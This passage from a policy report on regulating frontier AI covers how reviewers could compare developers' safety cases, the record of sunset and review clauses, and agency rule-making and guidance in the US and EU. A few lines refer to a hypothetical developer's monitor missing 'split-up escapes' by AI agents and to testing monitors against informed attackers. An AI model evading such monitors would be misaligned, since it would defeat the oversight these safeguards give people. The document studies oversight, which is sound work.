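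This would provide two of the things that a reviewer of Alder and Birch needed, a common claim and comparable evidence, but it lacks a duty to answer. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions. BetaKit points out that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. A repository without Google's results would still be useful, but a company with an unusually weak safeguard could avoid the comparison by not taking part.

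| Arrangement | Who sees what | Must anyone change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Peers see the whole plant; other chief executives see the rating | In practice yes: the next team checks, and insurer and regulator add pressure |
| EU Signatory Taskforce | Companies hear one another's views and the AI Office's readings | Not as a result of the meetings, but the office's readings affect how it judges compliance |
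| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Each tests the other's public models; the public sees the results | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members see shared warnings | No |
| METR's 2026 pilot | METR sees internal models and private information from four companies | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Six evaluators see nearly what employees see | No, but METR can publish its criticism |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each sees material for an agreed question | No |
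| Paris call | The public would see non-sensitive results | No sanctions announced |

### Secrets, competition and dangerous details

Trade secrets are currently the biggest obstacle to comparing safety cases. A company's training methods are commercially valuable, but they are also part of the evidence about whether its models are safe. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed a rule against embedding the same evaluator at two companies at once. That would protect secrets but stop anyone from comparing the companies at first hand. Anthropic has chosen a milder protection, generally withholding its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

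Public examiners could compare safety cases across developers. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for the state. Their agency can ask several banks the same question, compare the answers under a legal duty of secrecy, and tell each bank where it falls behind without revealing how the others do better. The AI Office could do the same with the documents it already holds. In the United States, a federal appeals court also protected voluntary disclosure in 1992, when it allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep INPO's reports confidential, partly so that the industry would keep sending them.

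Competition law is also a concern, because rivals who exchange plans may coordinate them. Telling each other how a monitor failed should seldom be a problem. But a forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier also reveals roughly when a company expects to have a stronger product, and an agreement to delay training until every company has a certain safeguard could look like an agreement to restrict output. Companies can reduce the danger by sending forecasts separately to the authority, which publishes only a range. In the United States, they can also ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would object to a planned arrangement.

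Some details are too dangerous to circulate. To argue that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a developer may have to explain which steps are hard and how close the model came to solving them. Specialists can examine this in private and report whether the argument holds. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but according to Reuters it is in the tier that needs approval to publish. Because the Paris repository will contain only non-sensitive results, it will also be least informative about the worst dangers. A government body with security clearance, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, might compare these parts of the safety cases on everyone else's behalf.

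### Who can do the reviewing

Few people can judge this evidence, and they often have little time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers later complained that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

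The work would not take an enormous number of people, however. If Apollo's team is typical, testing four claims at one company takes 24 person-months. Testing the same four at six companies once a year would take 144 person-months, or 12 people working full time. Finding 12 people whom all six companies trust would be harder than paying them. INPO solves part of this problem by borrowing staff from its members. AI companies could lend safety researchers to a common team for a few months, but they would worry about what the researchers might learn and take back to their own employers.

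Who pays reviewers also affects what they can say. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to act as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. If an authority paid reviewers from a levy on all frontier developers, they could criticise a company without risking their income.

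Reviewers also need staff who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Irrevocable written permission to answer reviewers' questions would help.

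### When everyone is wrong, or too polite

Peer reviewers can all make the same mistake. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO's reviewers concentrated on how well people operated their plants and largely did not examine plant design. A team could therefore review a well-run plant favorably even if its sea wall was too low. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to emergency planning and some aspects of plant design, and its members committed to a review at least every four years.

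Adding more peer reviewers from the same industry wouldn't correct a mistake they all share. A regulator could appoint one reviewer whose only task is to attack whatever all the safety cases have in common, much as OpenAI's internal dissenters do for a single training run. Keeping some variety would also help, because if a regulator told every developer to copy Birch's monitor, they would all share any flaw in it.

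Politeness may be harder to address, because reviewers have good reasons for it. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion, and that it was slow to contest redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. A stricter evaluator might have learned less, since the companies could have denied it access.

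INPO's reviewers also depend on the goodwill of the people they review. But a utility can't end the relationship without losing its insurance, and the regulator can step in if the utility ignores the findings. An AI authority could give reviewers a similar position by requiring developers to tell it in writing when they withdraw from a review or decline to explain why their safeguard is weaker than a competitor's. The authority would then ask the question itself. Apollo has a small version of this power in its agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can't publish the information, but it can tell readers that OpenAI refused.

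## Sunset and review clauses

Comparing safety cases may show that a rule accepts weak evidence, but somebody with authority still has to change the rule. Legislators can make that change more likely by writing a sunset or review clause into the original law. These clauses differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

### Four defaults

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to examine the rule by a set date but leaves it in force either way. Legislators can also write a rule that becomes stricter on a set date, or name a different rule to replace it on that date.

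| Clause | If nobody acts | Who gains bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The safety case requirement disappears | Anyone who can block renewal and could live without the rule |
| Mandatory review | The requirement stays as it is, even if the report is late | Those who like the present rule; the reviewer has some influence over what lawmakers discuss |
| Automatic tightening | The same requirement gets stricter, for example from a 99% detection rate to 99.9% | Those content with the stricter level, since companies must ask for relief |
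| Stated fallback | Another rule takes over, such as official permission for each training run | Those who mind the fallback least |

In each case the advantage lies with whoever can most comfortably let the deadline pass.

Sunset clauses suit some laws much better than others. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) found that legislatures often put them in COVID-19 laws, mainly so that restrictions would last no longer than necessary. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends them for surveillance powers, which tend to expand and become entrenched. If laws like these lapse by accident, citizens regain some freedom. A safety case mandate restricts a few companies to protect everyone else, so an accidental lapse would leave the public less protected.

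### The argument for temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the best-known defence of such laws, the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen points out that a temporary and a permanent law can have the same content and differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This matters because passing a law is laborious. A bad permanent law stays in force unless its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it, while a bad temporary law expires unless its supporters assemble a new majority to renew it.

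Gersen thinks temporary laws help most with newly recognised risks, when legislators know little and may be reacting to a recent shock. Legislators can act at once, learn from the results, and decide again on a set date. They also spread the work of making the decision over time, which makes it easier to experiment. Gersen's historical example is the American Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate and vote on the army regularly, and give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

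In the terms of the two-period model, Gersen claims that an expiry date raises *q*, the chance that someone revises an early rule. It does raise the chance of a second vote, but the legislature can use that vote to change the date and leave the rest of the rule as it is. Gersen also acknowledges that lawmakers might examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

Kysar (2011) argues more broadly that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Lynch (2017), in *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, sees no need for an expiry date, because Congress can oversee a programme and amend a deficient law at any time. That is true, but few agencies review their rules even though they can also do so at any time.

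Sofia Ranchordás, another legal scholar, has studied sunset clauses alongside experimental regulations, which typically apply for a limited time to a limited group so that officials can evaluate the results. Businesses often complain that temporary rules make it hard to plan. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, Ranchordás (2015) replies that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for the law to keep up with society, and so to provide enough certainty in the long run. Ranchordás also discusses "sunrise clauses", which set out the legal constraints on risky technologies before they arrive.

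But an expiry date alone doesn't make a rule an experiment. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design limits the internal validity of many legal experiments, meaning that nobody can be confident the rule caused the result. A safety case mandate that covered every developer from the same day would have this problem even if it expired.

### What happened in the American states

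The largest trial of sunset clauses began in Colorado in 1976. Reformers there thought state agencies outlived their usefulness because nobody had to justify them, so the legislature gave its regulatory agencies expiry dates. By the early 1980s about three dozen states had similar laws. Roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990, largely because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies.

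Many of the agencies under review were boards that license an occupation, such as barbers or plumbers. The licensed workers had strong reasons to defend their board, while customers who paid slightly more for a haircut had little reason to oppose it. In 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Reviewers recommended closure much more often, but legislators usually kept the licence.

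Reviews did more to change agencies than to end them. Texas has the most developed system. Before an agency's expiry date, which typically comes every 12 years, the agency evaluates itself, the staff of a standing commission of legislators and members of the public investigate it, and the commission holds hearings and proposes a bill. Since 1977 Texas has abolished around 40 agencies, merged about 50 and altered many others. The commission's staff have an interest in presenting this as a success, but the legislature at least has their reports when it votes.

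Even under this system, politicians can use an expiry date as leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held back a routine bill to keep the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, from expiring. He did so to put pressure on the house over property taxes and over which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The bill gave him leverage because hardly anyone involved wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

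### Renewal without much review

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, is closer to the situation Gersen had in mind. According to *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions*, about half of the Act's changes to surveillance law were due to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline forced Congress to decide whether to keep them, and *USA PATRIOT Act Expiring Provisions* (Smith, 2011) notes that the next renewal made all but two of them permanent.

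Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, traces the two provisions that remained temporary, together with a third from 2004. Congress postponed their expiry at least six times by 2011, once by only about three months. One of them, Section 215, let the government obtain business records and other "tangible things". The National Security Agency was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, without the public's knowledge. The Justice Department's inspector general audited the use of Section 215 between 2007 and 2009, but the public version of the audit did not appear until May 2015, after four further renewals.

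Edward Snowden's leak of secret documents in 2013 changed the debate. The three provisions expired on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress restored them with new limits on what the government could collect. The sunset helped because supporters of surveillance needed a new law and had to make concessions to get it. But the information came from a leak, and the earlier deadlines had passed without its disclosure. The provisions lapsed again in March 2020, and a year later Congress still had not renewed them.

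If developers' safety cases stayed secret and the regulator published little, a legislature deciding whether to renew a safety case mandate would be in much the same position as Congress in 2011.

### A lapse that hardly anyone wanted

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. Congress gave it a ten-year sunset. In 2025 a House committee voted unanimously to renew it, and a long extension had bipartisan support in the Senate. But it expired overnight on 30 September, along with the federal government's funding, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported.

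Congress has since renewed the law only for short periods. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that Congress restored it on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days during another shutdown. It also reports that a spending bill signed on 3 February extended the law to the end of September. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that this renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. Another stopgap then extended the law to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

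The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he has blocked any long renewal that lacks an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has passed a ten-year extension as part of its annual defence bill. Renewing the legal protection for reporting computer viruses therefore also depends partly on whether Congress can agree about the war with Iran. In early December, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that disputes over the war were complicating both the defence bill and the next funding bill.

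The damage so far seems modest. The Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running during the first lapse, and Mayer Brown (2025) advised that the protections still covered anything companies had shared before the lapse. Computer Weekly judged that the effect on sharing was limited. An opinion article in CyberScoop claimed that alerts were delayed and that ransomware activity detected on healthcare networks rose 12%, but ransomware activity can rise for many reasons. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from joining.

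Section 702, a separate surveillance power, lapsed on 12 June 2026 for an equally unrelated reason. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had been close to an extension until President Trump chose an acting intelligence chief whom Democrats would not accept. Collection could probably continue, however. *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (Shutt, 2026) explains that an earlier Congress had planned for a lapse by letting existing court certifications run to the end of their term, in March 2027. Legislators disagreed about whether this provision would survive litigation, but it was clearly better than having none.

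### Does evaluation come before renewal?

The record suggests that an expiry date alone does not produce an evaluation in time for the vote. Texas gets an evaluation because the law assigns people to write it and gives them time. Congress renewed Section 215 repeatedly before the public had the relevant audit.

In the cybersecurity case, Congress did have evidence. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent inspector general reviews had not found any sharing of personal information that violated the Act. This finding was useful because privacy had been a main worry in 2015, but it did not remove Paul's objection. The research service also lists plausible improvements, such as covering AI and the computers that control power plants and pipelines. The February renewal made none of them and changed only the expiration date, according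 to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

Short extensions may even take time away from revision. Daniel wanted Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years to allow time to update it properly, and complained that the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy.

### The clauses in today's AI laws

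The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on reviews and reports. None of them gives its safety duties an expiry date or a stricter fallback.

Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must assess whether the AI Office has enough powers. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole, including the duties on the most capable models, and propose amendments "where appropriate". This gives the Commission considerable control, because the Parliament and the member states normally cannot amend an EU law until the Commission has proposed a change. The Code's two-year review is quicker but is not written into the Act.

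The Act also lets the Commission update certain technical provisions by itself, including the computing threshold for systemic risk. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the member states object, so a deadlock leaves it in place. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before each period ends, which should give the Parliament and the member states time to read the report before deciding whether to object.

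In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This is sensible because a threshold based on computing power or revenue can soon cover the wrong companies. But a review limited to definitions would only address who has to follow the law, not whether the companies' safety frameworks prevent harm. The state's emergency services office must also publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents developers report, which could provide some evidence of whether the frameworks work. Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations, and it is free to ignore them.

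The RAISE Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report every year. The office might well learn enough to propose a better rule, but it couldn't force the legislature to vote on one.

### A safety case mandate in a year of deadlock

Suppose Congress requires a safety case before every frontier training run and sets the requirement to expire on 31 December 2029. That autumn, nearly everyone wants to renew it, but one committee chair holds up the renewal to get an unrelated concession, and the requirement lapses.

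From 1 January, developers no longer have to file safety cases for new runs. They remain liable for false statements in old ones, because a general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law unless that law says otherwise. The regulator can't make Alder explain why its monitor missed the split-up escapes. If the temporary law had protected shared documents from disclosure and antitrust claims, companies might also stop voluntarily showing one another their evidence.

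If the rule lapsed, most developers would probably go on writing safety cases for a while, as most companies went on sharing information about cyber threats. They would still have the staff, and they would expect the rule to return. The developer most likely to stop would be the one that had found the requirement most inconvenient, perhaps because its safety case was weak.

Congress could later renew the mandate retroactively, but that would help much less than it did in the cybersecurity case. A retroactive liability shield can protect a company for information it shared during the lapse, but a retroactive safety case requirement cannot make a company consider containment before a run that has already finished. If six developers each started a run every two weeks, a lapse of about six weeks, like the first one in 2025, would let about 18 runs begin without a required safety case.

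*A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes sunsets tied to a date from those tied to an event. An event-based clause could prevent a gap between rules by letting a mandate expire only once its replacement is in force. The mandate would then remain in force during a legislative deadlock, but the legislature would no longer be under pressure to agree on a replacement.

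A stated fallback keeps up the pressure to act, but how strict it should be is harder to decide than it seems, as a simple bargaining model shows. In the model, possible rules range from 0, no requirement, to 10, a ban on frontier training. The existing safety case rule is at 5. A majority of legislators prefers a 6, while the committee chair, who decides what they vote on, prefers a 3. The chair makes one proposal, and the majority accepts it if it is at least as close to 6 as the fallback is.

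| Default if no bill passes | What the majority would accept | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the mandate expires | Anything | 3 |
| 5: the mandate continues | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 6: the mandate continues with slightly stronger evidence | Only 6 | 6 |
| 8: official permission for each run | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 10: a ban on frontier training | 2 to 10 | 3 |

Expiry lets the chair cut the rule to 3, although the majority wanted to strengthen it. A ban as the fallback produces the same result, because the majority dislikes a ban so much that it will accept a weak rule to avoid one. The best fallback for the majority is the rule it wants. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* reaches a related conclusion with its own model of renewal, where the outcome depends on the permanent policy underlying the temporary one and on whether key legislators can accept that policy.

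Unlike a penalty default for companies, this fallback must be acceptable to the legislators themselves. Another assumption of the model is that the chair cares only about strictness. A chair who wants something else may let the deadline pass whatever the fallback is, and the fallback then becomes law.

Both outcomes have occurred in the United States. In 1984 Congress passed a ban on disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land, which would take effect in stages on a series of dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. Companies that would normally have lobbied for delay now needed the standards, and the agency finished the last batch by the final deadline in May 1990. But in 2011 Congress scheduled automatic budget cuts that were meant to be too crude for either party to tolerate. The parties failed to agree on an alternative, and the cuts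 took effect in March 2013.

A reasonable fallback for a safety case mandate would be the existing rule with one stronger evidence requirement, such as testing every monitor against an informed attacker. An independent evaluator could report on that requirement nine months before the deadline. A clause with this fallback would be harder to pass, since some legislators vote for a temporary rule because they expect it to expire.

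## Slow rule-making and the use of guidance to revise requirements

Legislators who pass a safety case mandate would probably leave details, such as how a developer must test its monitor, to an agency. The agency could then correct a mistake without waiting for another vote. In the United States, however, an agency that wants to change a binding rule has to repeat the procedure it used to make the rule. Many legal scholars think this procedure has become so slow that agencies avoid it and leave outdated rules in force.

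### How an American agency changes a rule

Suppose an agency's rule lets developers test their monitors with planted violations. After comparing Alder's safety case with Birch's, the agency wants to require tests with an informed attacker instead. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it has to use notice and comment to change the rule.

A US agency's staff first collect evidence and draft a proposal. If the change is important enough, the White House's regulatory office reviews the draft, which can take three months. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments, often for 30 to 60 days. It must then answer every comment that raises a material point and explain the basis of its final rule. After a second White House review, the agency publishes the rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

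Alder can then sue. A court will set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary and capricious", and judges applying this test often take a "hard look" at whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choices. Dropping a requirement is no easier, because the same test applies. In 1983 the Supreme Court used it to rule against the highway safety agency, which had withdrawn a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts.

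The threat of a lawsuit also affects the earlier steps. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, points out that courts reject a proposal that doesn't foreshadow the final rule or leaves out a study on which the agency relied. An agency that learns something surprising from the comments may therefore have to publish a new proposal. It is safest for the agency to settle nearly everything before it asks for comments. An experimentalist would want the opposite, because the comments are one of the agency's main chances to learn.

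### The ossification debate

The best-known version of the complaint is McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), which argued that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had made rule-making rigid, and that agencies were beginning to look for ways around it that gave the public less say. Scholars call this the ossification thesis. Its proponents mainly blame the courts, and to a lesser extent Congress and the White House.

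In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected the 2,792 notice-and-comment proposals that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990 and looked for a final rule following each one. If rule-making ossified in the mid-1970s, the department should afterwards have issued fewer rules, abandoned more proposals, taken longer to finalize the rest, and turned to informal substitutes.

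Only the prediction about delay held up. The department's output rose by more than half, and the number of regulations it published without a comment process stayed flat or fell. The other results were:

| | Proposals up to 1975 | Proposals from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Of those, final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
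| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department still finished most rules within a year, and only 17 took five years or more, so the Yackees don't conclude that rule-making now takes too long. They also think officials may have used some of the extra time well. In 1959 the Park Service could address public comments in one sentence, without saying whether it had received any. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on a rule for signs and structures in one Washington park.

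Other studies also give reason to doubt that procedural requirements greatly slow rule-making. The Yackees' earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found signs that procedural constraints speed rules up, though the effect may reverse as a proposal ages. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 environmental rules in which White House review had little connection with how long a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and again found that agencies issue plenty of rules.

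Pierce replies that the Yackees tested the wrong claim. He agrees that agencies can issue uncontroversial rules quickly, and that most rules are uncontroversial, but the thesis concerns the hundred or so rules a year that have large economic effects. He also objects that the Yackees counted time only from when the agency published its proposal. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules and found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. At that pace, an agency that finished a rule today would have begun work in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

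The Yackees' own figures partly support Pierce. After 1973 the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species, where the science can be complex and the politics heated. Rules about the evidence in a safety case would probably resemble the endangered species rules. But Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically measured how long high-stakes rules take, so his side relies mostly on case studies. In a comment published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he proposes judging agencies by the deadlines in their statutes, which they rarely meet. Nobody can count the rules that agencies never proposed because they expected to lose in court.

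### The exposure limits of 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, is one of the clearest examples of an agency that could not replace outdated rules. The 1970 law that created OSHA gave it two years to adopt existing standards without public comment. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 425 limits on chemicals in workplace air, mostly from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had drawn up in 1968. The court in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992) described these limits as "start-up" standards, and a legal casebook, H2O's *Updating the PELs*, calls them interim. Congress expected OSHA to keep improving them but set no expiry date.

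After that, OSHA could change a limit only through a procedure stricter than ordinary notice and comment, with a public hearing if anyone asked for one. In 1980 the Supreme Court also required it to show that workers faced a significant risk at the existing level of exposure. By 1988 the agency had issued only 24 standards for particular substances, and it calculated that reviewing all the chemicals then in use would take decades at that pace.

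So OSHA tried to update the limits all at once. In June 1988 it proposed new or stricter limits for more than 400 substances, and 226 days later it issued a final rule covering 428. The rule lowered 212 limits and added 164. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year. For most of the chemicals, OSHA checked whether studies had found harm at concentrations below the existing limit and, if so, chose a lower one with a margin for safety, rather than estimating each chemical's risk.

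Companies sued because they thought there was too little evidence for the limits, and trade unions sued partly because they thought several limits were too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428 limits, although the parties had challenged only 23 of them individually. The judges accepted that one rule could cover many substances, but OSHA had to justify each limit separately, with an estimate of the risk and evidence that the affected industries could comply. They also accepted that the agency meant well and that a mass update might have been the only practical way to make progress, but wrote that OSHA had to ask Congress to change the law if it wanted to work that way.

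OSHA tried again in 1995 with a list of 60 priority substances, which it narrowed to 20 and then to seven. It studied the seven for several years but issued no rule, partly because companies had reduced exposure to some of them on their own.

Most of the 1971 limits are therefore still in force. ISHN's *OSHA chemical exposure standards dangerously out of date* reports that OSHA has never updated 95% of them. By its own count, OSHA has set new limits for 16 substances under the full procedure since 1970. At that rate, it would need about 1,500 years to set limits for 428. EHS Today's *With New Web Resources, OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't* gives OSHA's limit for the solvent toluene as 200 parts per million. The hygienists' association, whose old list OSHA copied, now recommends 20. OSHA describes many of its limits as inadequate and publishes stricter ones beside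 them, which employers need not follow.

By the Yackees' measures, the 1989 rule would have counted as a success because OSHA finished it in well under a year. Such measures don't capture what courts later do to a rule or what an agency stops attempting as a result. However, OSHA's statute demands more proof than most. A legislature could spare an AI regulator this burden by letting it revise evidence requirements on the best information available, without separate proof for each one.

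### Guidance as a shortcut

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts two kinds of guidance, interpretive rules and policy statements, from notice and comment, so an agency can publish them as soon as it has written them. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain what it thinks the law means, and a policy statement to explain how it plans to use its discretion. Parrillo (2018) notes a consensus that policy statements don't bind anyone, but finds the case law on interpretive rules confused.

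Agencies can also change guidance quickly. In 2006 the Department of Labor said that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed itself without inviting comments. An appeals court held that an agency needed notice and comment to reverse a settled interpretation of its own regulation. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because an agency that can issue an interpretation without notice and comment can also change it that way. A regulator that recommended the informed-attacker test in guidance could therefore replace it within weeks of finding a better one.

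But an agency can't turn a rule into guidance by calling it guidance. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency sent state officials a document on how much monitoring an air pollution permit should require, with a disclaimer at the end that it was only guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), an appeals court set the document aside because the agency was treating it as binding and had led the states to do the same. A court could set aside an AI regulator's guidance for the same reason if the regulator's staff rejected every safety case that lacked an informed-attacker test.

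In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Guidance lost less from this change than formal rules did, since courts had seldom given it the same deference. But the Court also said that an agency's reading deserves particular respect if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since, so a regulator that changes its reading every year as it learns from experience would get less respect. Legislators can reduce this problem by expressly giving the agency the power to decide what evidence is adequate, because the Court told judges to respect such grants of discretion within their limits.

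### Why companies obey advice

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on Parrillo's interviews with 135 officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners in eight areas of regulation. Companies often complain that they have no real choice about following guidance, and Parrillo finds that they are often right. He thinks this pressure comes from how modern regulation works and that officials usually don't intend it.

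The pressure to follow guidance is strongest where a company needs an agency's approval before it can act. Suppose a developer needs permission for each training run, an informed-attacker test costs $2 million, and arguing with the agency would delay the run at a cost of $50 million. The developer will pay for the test even if it has a better argument for the safety of its monitor. Companies under constant inspection also follow guidance, because they expect to break some rule eventually and want officials to trust them when they do. Their compliance officers' careers also depend on good relations with the agency. A company may also follow guidance because it fears an enforcement case, which would be expensive even if the company won.

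An agency can relieve the pressure by granting a company an exception, but the company's competitors then protest or ask for the same treatment, and members of Congress suspect favouritism. Agencies therefore often refuse exceptions in order to be fair. Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", under which an agency explains each exception in writing and then extends it to similar cases.

In a safety case regime, these explanations would also help the regulator learn. If Alder trained its agents on machines with no outside connection, the agency might excuse Alder from the informed-attacker test and publish the reason. Birch could then claim the same exception, and reviewers could check a year later whether the machines had stayed isolated. But someone has to study every request, and many agencies want a senior official to approve each exception. Parrillo warns that these officials have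 little time and often lack detailed knowledge of the case.

### The FDA's system

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, has the best-developed system for managing guidance. A binding regulation issued in 2000 sets out its "good guidance practices". For important or controversial guidance, the agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version. If waiting would be impractical, it can put the guidance into effect at once and take comments afterwards. It can also publish minor changes immediately. Anyone may comment on any guidance at any time.

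Each FDA guidance document must carry a date, a statement that it is not binding, and the title of any earlier guidance it replaces. It may not use words such as "must" except to describe an existing legal duty. A company may use another method that satisfies the law. FDA staff may also depart from guidance, but only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. These rules make it easy to find out which advice is current, and they give a company with a better idea a recognised way to propose it.

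The system's main weakness is that guidance can remain in draft for years. Companies tend to follow drafts anyway because they are the best available indication of what the agency wants, so an unfinished draft can work like a settled rule. The FDA handled its pandemic guidance better. In March 2023, two months before the public health emergency ended, it sorted about 70 COVID-19 documents into those that would end with the emergency, those that would last another 180 days, and those it planned to revise and keep.

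### Guidelines and standards in Brussels

The European Commission also uses guidelines to fill gaps in the AI Act. In April 2025 it consulted on planned guidelines for general-purpose models, suggesting that a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²² computing operations. After a month of comments, the final guidelines of 18 July raised the figure to 10²³, which suggests that the comments mattered. The process took 87 days from the start of the consultation, although this figure, as in the Yackees' study, leaves out the time the staff spent on their first draft. The Commission can update the guidelines whenever it thinks necessary, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

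Harmonised standards have taken much longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by the end of April 2025. Their committees, which work largely by consensus among industry experts and national delegations, missed that deadline. Mondaq (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems, partly to allow more time to finish the standards.

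Guidelines can be late too. The Act required the Commission to explain by 2 February 2026 how to tell whether a system is high-risk, but Mondaq dates even the draft to 19 May. Exempting officials from a slow procedure doesn't help much if they can't agree or have too few staff.

EU law has something close to Parrillo's principled flexibility. In a 2005 case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may depart from its own published guidelines only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. If the AI Office excused one developer from a test recommended in its guidelines, a rival could ask it to explain the exception.

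### The price of speed

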